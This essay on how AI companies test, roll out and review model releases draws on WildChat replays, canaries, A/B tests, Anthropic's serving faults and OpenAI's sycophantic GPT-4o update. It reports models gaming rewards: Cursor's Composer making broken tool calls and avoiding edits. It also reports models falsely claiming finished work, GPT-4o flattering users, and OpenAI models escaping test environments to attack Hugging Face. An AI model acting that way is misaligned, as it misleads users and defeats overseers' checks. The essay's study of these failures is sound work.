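WildChat is the obvious source of conversations to replay. It contains about a million anonymised conversations, collected in 2023 and 2024 from people who agreed to their publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the failure rates with those in real use. The average error was 2.44 for WildChat and 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted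 which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results are respectable for conversations two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, add that WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations had never shown it. An outside auditor who could see the model's tool calls could have discovered it this way. Companies usually hide a model's private reasoning from outsiders. Hiding it from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which the grader found much harder to spot.

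WildChat is much weaker on the kind of work that people now give to agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job, as for other faults.

Because WildChat is publicly available, it also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of its prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. The resulting ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour, for the 11 models that appeared in both. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Models with more everyday faults may also have more dangerous ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday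 faults. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may rate other OpenAI models too leniently. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model, so a judge from a different company would be a better check.

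## Trials with a small share of users

A trial with live users shows how people respond to a new model's answers, including whether they argue with them or give up on the product. A replay shows only how the model would have answered last month's users. The trial also runs the new model on the company's production servers, which a replay largely bypasses.

A canary release checks whether the new version is broken, while an A/B test usually checks whether users prefer it or get more done with it. A version that passes one may still fail the other. Flattering users doesn't make a chatbot crash more often, for example, and a much better model may still run on a server that drops one request in 50.

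### Canary releases, gradual rollouts and rollback

Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends comparing a canary, the part of a service running the new version, with a control that stays on the old version. According to ACM Queue (2018), Google's automatic system checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. Comparing the service before and after a change is riskier because usage also varies by day, for example between Sunday and Monday.

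Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends starting with 1% of traffic or less for a few hours to a day, then moving to 10%, 50% and 100%. At 1%, the team watches for crashes, errors and very slow responses. It also checks that the canary group has the expected number of users, because a mismatch means the software assigning users is faulty. Engagement and retention are too noisy to interpret until the later stages.

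In a chatbot, every reply becomes part of the next prompt, so if a conversation switches versions, a bad answer from the canary can make the control's next answer worse. The company should keep each conversation, and preferably each user, on one version.

A canary has to last at least as long as the work it is testing, which for a coding agent may be hours. Claude Code's caching bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a 30-minute canary could not have triggered it. Anthropic then promised soak periods, which hold a version at one stage for a set time so that slow faults can appear.

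Before the trial starts, the team sets a limit on how much worse the canary may perform than the control. If the canary exceeds that limit, the software stops the rollout and returns users to the old version, or alerts an engineer. Checking the results repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate, applied ten times at even intervals as data arrives, will raise at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Waiting until the end of the trial to check avoids this increase but leaves users on a version that may be broken.

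Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe Netflix's solution, a test that developers can check as often as they like. It starts from a limit on how far the observed distribution of, say, waiting times can be from the true one. With n observations and probability 1 − α, the observed share of waits below any given length is within

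ε = √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the true share, for all lengths at once. For 10,000 observations and α = 5%, ε is about 1.4 percentage points. The sequential version uses a wider margin that holds throughout the trial. The canary fails as soon as the two groups' distributions differ by more than their margins allow, and a second rule ends the trial when any remaining difference would be too small to matter. Because the test covers the whole distribution, it can catch a version with the same average wait but worse extremes, such as the occasional very long pauses that Claude Code users had on the high-effort setting.

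A company can roll back fastest if it keeps the old version running beside the new one, which takes twice as many machines. Rolling back can't restore a file that an agent has deleted or recall an email it has sent, so a new agent needs to start with a smaller share of users than a new chatbot does.

The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries, which try a change on a small share of users first, can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. The figure comes from ordinary software, where many failures produce an error code, whereas a chatbot returns the same success code for a wrong answer as for a right one.

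### What an A/B test measures

User ratings are an obvious measure of answer quality, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. A model used to detect pleasure or annoyance in their next messages found signs of either in about 8% of turns, and its labels matched human labels 75% of the time. Even perfect detection of mood would not fully measure quality, since a user may be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong.

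*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor measures the "Keep Rate" of its coding agent, the share of the agent's changes still in the user's files after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a model to judge from the user's replies whether the agent succeeded. Moving on to the next feature suggests success, while pasting in an error message suggests failure. In one A/B test, a more expensive model for summarising earlier work made almost no difference, so Cursor dropped the idea. Live measures also help Cursor catch versions that score well with an offline grader but work badly for developers.

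An average over all users can make a useful change look small. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain gave one group of users an agent with a tool that searches code by meaning. That group kept 0.3% more of the agent's code overall, but 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. The overall figure is lower partly because many requests need no search.

These measures are weaker evidence when the company also trains the model on them. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards and releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. The training process discarded broken tool calls, so the model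 learned to make them in tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed the second problem because they were also tracking how often the model made edits.

Teams stop many releases to protect secondary measures, often called guardrail metrics, such as crash rates or session length. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that about 12% of the company's A/B tests end in a shipped improvement, and that teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to prevent harm to these measures. Spotify offers its own tool for running such tests, so it has an interest in showing their value, but the figures suggest that teams are often wrong about a change's side effects.

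A trial on simulated users would expose nobody to a bad version. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) shows that a company can estimate the effect on real people by calibrating the simulated responses against human ones, if certain assumptions hold. The simulated trial depends on these assumptions for the validity that a trial on people gets from random assignment, and they are hardest to justify where simulation would save the most.

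### Three overlapping faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the software that serves Claude, which the company's benchmarks, spot checks and canaries did not catch in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so engineers have to keep several implementations of each model equivalent.

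The first fault began on August 5. Some ordinary requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would allow inputs of up to a million tokens, and those users got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to stay there for later messages. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's service, the share never rose above 0.18%. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, though the fix took longer to reach the cloud services.

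The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic applied on August 25 to its servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

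The third fault affected the choice of the next token. Claude is too large for one chip, so the serving software has to compare probabilities held on several chips. In December 2024, Anthropic had found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and had added a workaround. The token was dropped because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens highest.

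On August 26, Anthropic released a rewrite that fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, which should have been inaccurate only about unlikely ones. The compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The fault also behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic rolled the code back for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and, after noticing user reports that fitted the fault, for Opus 3 on September 12. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had never reproduced the fault there. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

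Customers heard little while this was going on. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of its public notices, records a September 9 announcement that two faults had been resolved. The announcement said the misrouting had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with the impact increasing from August 29. Users had little way to tell from this that the share had reached 16% at its worst.

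Anthropic gives several reasons for missing the faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a benchmark can still record a pass. For example, a coding agent may correct a syntax error after seeing the program fail. The evaluations were also noisy, and the company says it relied on them too heavily. Symptoms and failure rates differed between platforms, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent in as feedback, so they didn't have enough examples to reproduce. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change.

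Canaries are also weak here because each one tests a single change for a limited time. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests could easily pass such a test. More than three weeks later, a routine change to another part of the system multiplied that share by 20.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. The production evaluations are probably the most important remedy, because a test server with correct routing would have scored well throughout August.

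*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a way to run such checks at a thousandth of the cost of existing methods. The method requests a single token of output and compares the average probabilities of the candidate tokens over time. It can detect a change as small as one step of further training. However, it doesn't show whether the change made the model worse, and it could miss a fault that arises after the model has calculated the probabilities, as the compiler fault did.

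### Why a small fault disappears in the average

Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1% of normal replies and 5% of replies affected by a fault. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate is

0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 5% = 1.032%

For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1%, the formula for separate samples gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01032 × 0.98968] / (0.01032 − 0.01)² ≈ 1.5 million requests per group

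A canary that receives 1% of a product's ten million daily requests would need more than two weeks to collect that many. The number falls quickly as the fault spreads, because doubling the share of affected requests doubles the difference and cuts the required sample to about a quarter:

| Share of requests affected | Overall thumbs-down rate | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1.01% | about 16 million |
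| 0.8% | 1.032% | about 1.5 million |
| 16% | 1.64% | about 5,000 |
| 100% | 5% | about 280 |

These feedback rates are optimistic, since the developers whom Nam and colleagues studied rated only 0.6% of turns, positively or negatively. If users gave a thumbs-down to 0.3% of normal answers and 1.5% of faulty ones, detecting a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would take about 5.2 million requests per group. The formula also treats requests as independent, but one annoyed user may press the button ten times, and sticky routing repeatedly gave the same people bad answers. A live trial also can't reduce the noise by giving both versions the same prompts, as Kübler and colleagues do.

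The last row of the table shows why it helps to examine the affected requests separately. If the logs record which server answered each request, the team can compare short requests on the million-token servers with short requests elsewhere. About 280 of each would be enough, and if 0.8% of requests are affected, about 35,000 requests would include that many affected ones. The simplest split is by version. In Google's example, a canary that receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point.

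However, the team has to think of the right slice, and each extra slice it checks adds another chance of a false alarm. Users also aren't randomly assigned to slices, so a difference between two kinds of server may come from differences between their users.

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how the company investigated users' complaints about its coding agent in autumn 2025. The product's main measures had shown no immediate sign of trouble, so OpenAI had to find which groups of sessions were affected. Engineers trained models to predict whether users would keep coming back, based on details such as the hardware, software version and time of day, and also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both methods pointed to slight problems with some older machines, which OpenAI removed. A separate bug made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.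 OpenAI found no single large cause. It also changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact machine involved.

### Harms that users don't report

Breaking down trial results by subgroup helps reveal a fault only if users dislike it. In April 2025, for example, the A/B test of the sycophantic ChatGPT update seemed to show that users liked the update.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, flagging those that could distort a user's beliefs or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. The most common severe problem, a risk of badly distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up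 than average. An A/B test that counted thumbs-up ratings would therefore tend to favour a version that produced more of these risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether the higher ratings reflect a flaw in short-term ratings or a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

Some of these harms appear only later. Users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it. One said "it wasn't me". Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. Claude sometimes labelled a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account, and the person described couldn't give feedback. Harm can also build up, which a two-week trial that scores each reply separately can't show. One scripted message to a partner may be harmless, but Sharma and colleagues argue that someone who repeatedly acts on judgements that aren't their own may end up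 in a life that no longer reflects their values.

Counting how often people return has similar problems. In August 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a router that sent harder questions to slower reasoning models. Four months later, the company withdrew it for free users and those on its cheapest subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because people disliked waiting. The slower models were also more expensive to run. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience. But the router had also sent conversations showing signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI justified removing this protection by citing the newer default model's better scores on safety benchmarks, evidence that a count of daily users could not have provided.

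A company can cover some of these gaps by grading a sample of the trial's conversations for harms that users may like, including harms to other people. It can also keep a small group on the old version for several months and later ask both groups whether they regret acting on the product's advice. People who have stopped using the product will still be hard to reach.

### Testing on people who don't know

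Most people in these trials don't know they are taking part. The usual defence is that a company has to release new versions, and that without a trial everyone would get an untested version at once. If a version fails on a fifth of requests, it is better for 5% of users to get it than for everyone to. Companies also argue that nobody knows beforehand which version is better, and that users agreed to such tests in the terms of service.

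The first argument is convincing for a canary release, because its users face a risk they would have faced a few days later anyway, and they spare everyone else. It is weaker for an A/B test of something the company might never have released, such as a more affectionate tone that might keep people talking longer. The second argument fails if the company's own testers have already warned that one version is harmful. Few people read the terms of service, and agreeing to them is a poor substitute for consent when someone is asking a chatbot about a divorce or an illness.

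In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model partway through. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, publicly explained the test after what he called "strong reactions" from users (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT identified the active model only when asked. The switch was meant to protect users, but it affected those most likely to be upset by a sudden change of manner.

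The defence that small trials protect users doesn't apply to price tests. Zitron (2026) reported in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* that Claude Code had disappeared from the $20 plan on Anthropic's pricing pages. The company's head of growth called this a test on 2% of new sign-ups. But Anthropic had also temporarily changed its public support pages, so people outside the test could read that the plan no longer included Claude Code.

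Telling people exactly which version they have can distort a trial, because they may start looking for faults. A company can avoid most of this distortion by announcing that it runs trials, letting people opt out and later publishing what it tested. Opting out makes the sample less representative, but this is acceptable for tests of tone or emotional behaviour. Deciding whether to include users in evident distress is harder. Leaving them out protects them from an unproven version during the trial, but the company then won't know how that version responds to them until after the full release.

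## The decision to release

After testing, a company often has mixed evidence about a candidate. Test suites may show that it is better at mathematics, an expert may find its tone grating, and users in a small trial may be coming back more often. Someone has to decide whether to release the candidate, release it to fewer people, send it back for repairs or abandon it.

### Who decides, and what they write down

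Blocking tests make part of the decision automatic, but reviewers have to weigh everything else, including red teamers' findings, testers' impressions and trial results.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, shows how a company can divide authority over releases. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, even though it also has a business interest in releasing on time. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions.

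The committee can overrule the executives in turn, and it seems to have used this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. This is evidence that the committee does check severe risks, but it doesn't show whether the committee would delay a chatbot for having a bad personality.

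In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out reviews from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes three stages: research, staff use and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Before public release, the company runs more evaluations and reviews any alerts from staff use again. Outsiders also test the most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

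Reviewers also need to record their reasons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, requires a written justification for accepting a model's severe risks, including foreseeable conditions that might invalidate it. The same practice would work for quality. A reviewer might write that a chatbot's tendency to agree with users is acceptable while memory is off, which would warn the team that later turns memory on. The record should also include the warnings that reviewers set aside, so the company can check which kinds tend to be right.

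OpenAI would like to go further and write safety cases, the kind of structured, evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI had much less formal rules for judging a model's behaviour when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. It had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, its engineers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate.

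Part of this training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal probably made the problem worse, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Memory also made it worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it generally does.

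Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, hypothetically, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on users' reactions score them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' reactions have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w overall and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds one third. If two changes each add 0.2 to w, starting from zero, the honest answer still scores higher when either change is tested alone. Together they raise w to 0.4, and the model learns to flatter.

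OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the process.

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had listed it as something to look for in hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

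OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the numbers, and it launched because of the positive signals from users in the A/B test. It later called the decision "the wrong call". Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had just rewarded the model for earning. The test's other measures were preferences between pairs of answers and product usage.

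The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

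### What OpenAI promised, and what its critics wanted

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the failure, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The company said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in the system prompt, and let people choose between several default personalities. The postmortem of May 2 added changes to the release process:

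| Weakness | Promised change |
|---|---|
| Problems of behaviour did not formally block a launch | Approve behaviour explicitly for each launch, and block on proxy measures or testers' impressions even if the A/B test looks good |
| Testers' doubts counted for too little | Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision |
| No release test covered sycophancy | Add one, and test more of the behaviour that the Model Spec describes |
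| The A/B test lacked the right signals | Improve these tests, and sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase |
| OpenAI had not announced the update | Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations |

Neither account promised to stop training on thumbs-up ratings.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Willison was also surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using the ratings in training for the first time, after collecting them for years. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, put more of the blame on missing tests. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), Adler wrote that OpenAI should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the repaired version was any better.

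A broader criticism is that OpenAI tests only for faults that somebody has already named. A sycophancy test should catch the next sycophantic model, but it won't detect subtle contempt. Testing everything in the Model Spec would be an improvement because the document covers far more behaviour than any list of past failures, though it still leaves out whatever OpenAI didn't foresee.

The promise to block launches on testers' impressions is the best answer to this criticism, since a tester can dislike something without having a name for it. But OpenAI didn't say how strong an impression has to be, or who has to be persuaded. Some critics would give testers a veto, which would be too much if one person's dislike could stop a launch indefinitely, because testers have tastes of their own. A right to pause would be more practical. If two testers thought something was wrong, the release would wait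 a fixed number of days while the team tried to identify the problem.

### When a vague warning should outweigh a good metric

A release decision can go wrong by delaying a sound candidate (a false alarm) or by releasing a faulty one (a missed fault). With the same evidence, a company that wants fewer missed faults has to accept more false alarms. How many it should accept depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

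Let p be the probability that the candidate has a serious fault, H the cost of releasing it with that fault, and D the cost of a delay. A delay helps only if the team finds the fault, which it does with probability s. Delaying is worthwhile if

p × s × H > D

The hard part is estimating p from a vague warning and a favourable trial. Here is an example with assumed numbers:

- One candidate in 20 has a serious fault.
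- Testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty candidates and 15% of sound ones.
- The A/B test looks good for 95% of sound candidates.
- A delay costs 1 unit, and releasing a faulty candidate costs 10.
- During a delay, the team has a 70% chance of finding a fault that is there.

With these costs, a delay pays if p is above 1 / (0.7 × 10), or about 14%. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a fault by how much more likely that evidence is from a faulty candidate than from a sound one. If people enjoy the fault, as they can with flattery, the A/B test will look good for faulty candidates just as often as for sound ones, so it changes nothing:

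p / (1 − p) = (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.60 / 0.15) × (0.95 / 0.95) ≈ 0.21, so p ≈ 17%

The company should delay. If the fault were instead one that users would dislike, such as slow or broken answers, so that only 20% of faulty candidates did well in the trial, the last factor would become 0.20 / 0.95 and p would fall to about 4%. The company should then release, even though the testers' warning is just as strong as before.

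| Evidence, with a good A/B result in every case | Chance of a serious fault | Expected harm avoided by a delay that costs 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning; users would like the fault | 2% | 0.2 | Release |
| One warning; users would dislike the fault | 4% | 0.3 | Release |
| One warning; users would like the fault | 17% | 1.2 | Delay |
| Two independent warnings; users would like the fault | 46% | 3.2 | Delay |

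When testers have concerns but a metric looks favourable, reviewers should ask whether the metric would have looked worse if the testers were right. In April 2025, ratings and usage figures would probably have looked good whether or not the testers were right, so they were not grounds for dismissing the testers' unease.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If testers felt uneasy about half of all sound candidates, a warning would raise the chance of a fault only from 5% to 6%, and the company should release the candidate. Two warnings are also weaker evidence if the testers have talked to each other. A company can estimate these figures from its own records, although they will contain few serious faults.

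Most warnings will be false alarms, even when acting on them is worthwhile. Out of 100 candidates in this example, testers would warn about three of the five faulty ones and 14 of the 95 sound ones. If all five faults were ones that users would like, the company would delay 17 launches and find about two faults. It would benefit slightly overall, but managers who remembered the 14 needless delays might well stop heeding the warnings.

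Delaying an update to a product that already works often does little harm. If the GPT-4o update had been delayed, ChatGPT users would have kept the previous version, which they got back a few days later anyway. The team can shorten the delay by asking the uneasy testers for examples and running similar prompts through both versions.

### Is quick correction enough?

A company that can correct a fault quickly has less reason to delay a release, because the harm, H, is smaller. If a fast rollback halves the harm in the example from 10 to 5, the expected benefit of a delay after one warning falls to about 0.6, and releasing becomes the better choice. OpenAI argues similarly that it can't predict every problem, that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style, and that it will keep moving quickly to fix what it finds.

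The April rollback partly supports this view. OpenAI changed the system prompt about three days after the rollout began and restored the old model two days later. But the fault was conspicuous, and users complained at once. Fast correction helps little when users are slow to notice a fault or like its effects. Claude Code's three faults took weeks to sort out in 2026 because they looked like ordinary variation in the agent's work.

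The rollback also could not undo any harmful decisions users had already made on the model's advice. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might "make meaningful life decisions" based on advice meant only to make them feel good. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had led one in 100,000 of them to make a decision they later regretted, that would be 5,000 people.

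The argument for learning from real use is stronger when few people are exposed, but a small release limits the damage from mistakes only if someone is measuring the harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few employees used a model trained for long tasks and found failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused their access, built new evaluations, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The sycophantic update had also gone to a small group first, in the A/B test, but OpenAI was mainly measuring whether they liked it.

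### Pressure on testing time

Delay seems worse to a company whose competitors are about to release something. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report from April 11, 2025, two weeks before the ChatGPT update, that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that the testing had also become less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week under the new schedule, which one current tester called "reckless".

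The number of days is an imperfect measure of testing. Automated suites can finish in hours what once took weeks, so a shorter schedule doesn't necessarily mean fewer tests. Hands-on testing is much harder to compress. Suppose ten testers each hold 20 conversations a day and a fault appears in one in 5,000 conversations. They have an 18% chance of seeing it in five working days and a 99% chance in six months. Testers also need time to work out why something bothers them.

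Nothing in OpenAI's postmortem suggests that a lack of time caused the sycophancy failure. Another month of the same evaluations would have produced the same good scores. With more time, the testers who thought the model was slightly off might have found out why, if somebody had asked them to.

Pressure to release can also affect how safely a company runs its tests. A New York Times report, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails in which two employees told executives that the newest models lacked appropriate monitoring during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security protocols. Months later, its models broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company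 Hugging Face and other organisations.

This account comes from employees who were not authorised to speak, though the newspaper saw the messages. It can't show that better monitoring would have prevented the attack, but monitoring might have let OpenAI stop it sooner. The warning was far more specific than "slightly off". Employees had warned Google just as plainly about Bard, so even a clear warning doesn't guarantee that executives will act.

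Companies sometimes hold products back. Google delayed a Gemini model in 2026 because its coding fell short of internal goals. It is easier to justify a delay for poor coding than for a vague warning, since customers would notice poor coding at once and compare the product with its rivals. Companies are most likely to release on schedule despite a fault when it won't hurt sales in the first week.

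### What laws and voluntary commitments require

A company under this kind of pressure may need an outside rule to make it wait. Existing laws on advanced models deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's governance framework explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. For California, OpenAI documents how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and reports the results for each model the law covers. For the EU, it also has to update a model's report if the reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether its most capable models need such an update.

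The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It addresses severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The ChatGPT update would probably have fallen outside it. The framework's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations and election interference, and OpenAI thinks monitoring after release often suits these risks better than testing beforehand. Under these rules, a company still decides how thoroughly to test a chatbot's tone, accuracy or usefulness.

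How demanding the California law is in practice will depend partly on how the state applies it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House on dates for carrying out a voluntary accord from September. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, by December 31 each company will form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. Each will also announce a process by then for introducing internal controls, including some meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027,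 and an independent committee of each company's board should meet by the same date to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments lets an auditor delay a release. An auditor could still make a warning harder for executives to ignore by taking it to the board.

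Outside assessors can judge a company's decisions better if they can see how it makes them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends giving independent evaluators much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees have. An assessor with that kind of access could read emails in which employees asked for better monitoring, along with the executives' replies. The report also recommends that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models.

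## Detecting failures after release

A company can roll back a faulty release only after somebody has noticed the fault. News of faults arrives through several channels, which differ in what they catch and how fast (the speeds here are rough):

| Channel | What it catches best | Usual speed | What or who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Answers that users clearly like or dislike | Seconds to send, days to show a trend | Most users, who never press them, and faults that people enjoy |
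| Bug commands in coding agents | Repeatable faults, with the session attached | Hours to days | Beginners, and people who can't share their code |
| Support tickets | Lost work, billing errors, broken features | Hours to days | People who give up without writing |
| Social media | Odd or alarming behaviour that others can repeat | Hours, once a post spreads | Private or embarrassing conversations |
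| Automatic alarms | Crashes, errors and slow replies | Minutes | Wrong answers that arrive without an error |
| Outside researchers | Security holes and jailbreaks | Weeks to months | Everyday annoyances |
| The press | Harm that makes a story | Days to months | Dull faults and little-known products |

### Complaints from users

Chatbot users complain in their messages far more often than they give praise. In Nam and colleagues' study of Google developers, about 7% of turns showed annoyance and 1% showed pleasure. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) likewise finds that complaints are frequent later in a conversation and praise is rare. However, a third of the developers' conversations contained only one user message, so they included no reaction to the chatbot's reply.

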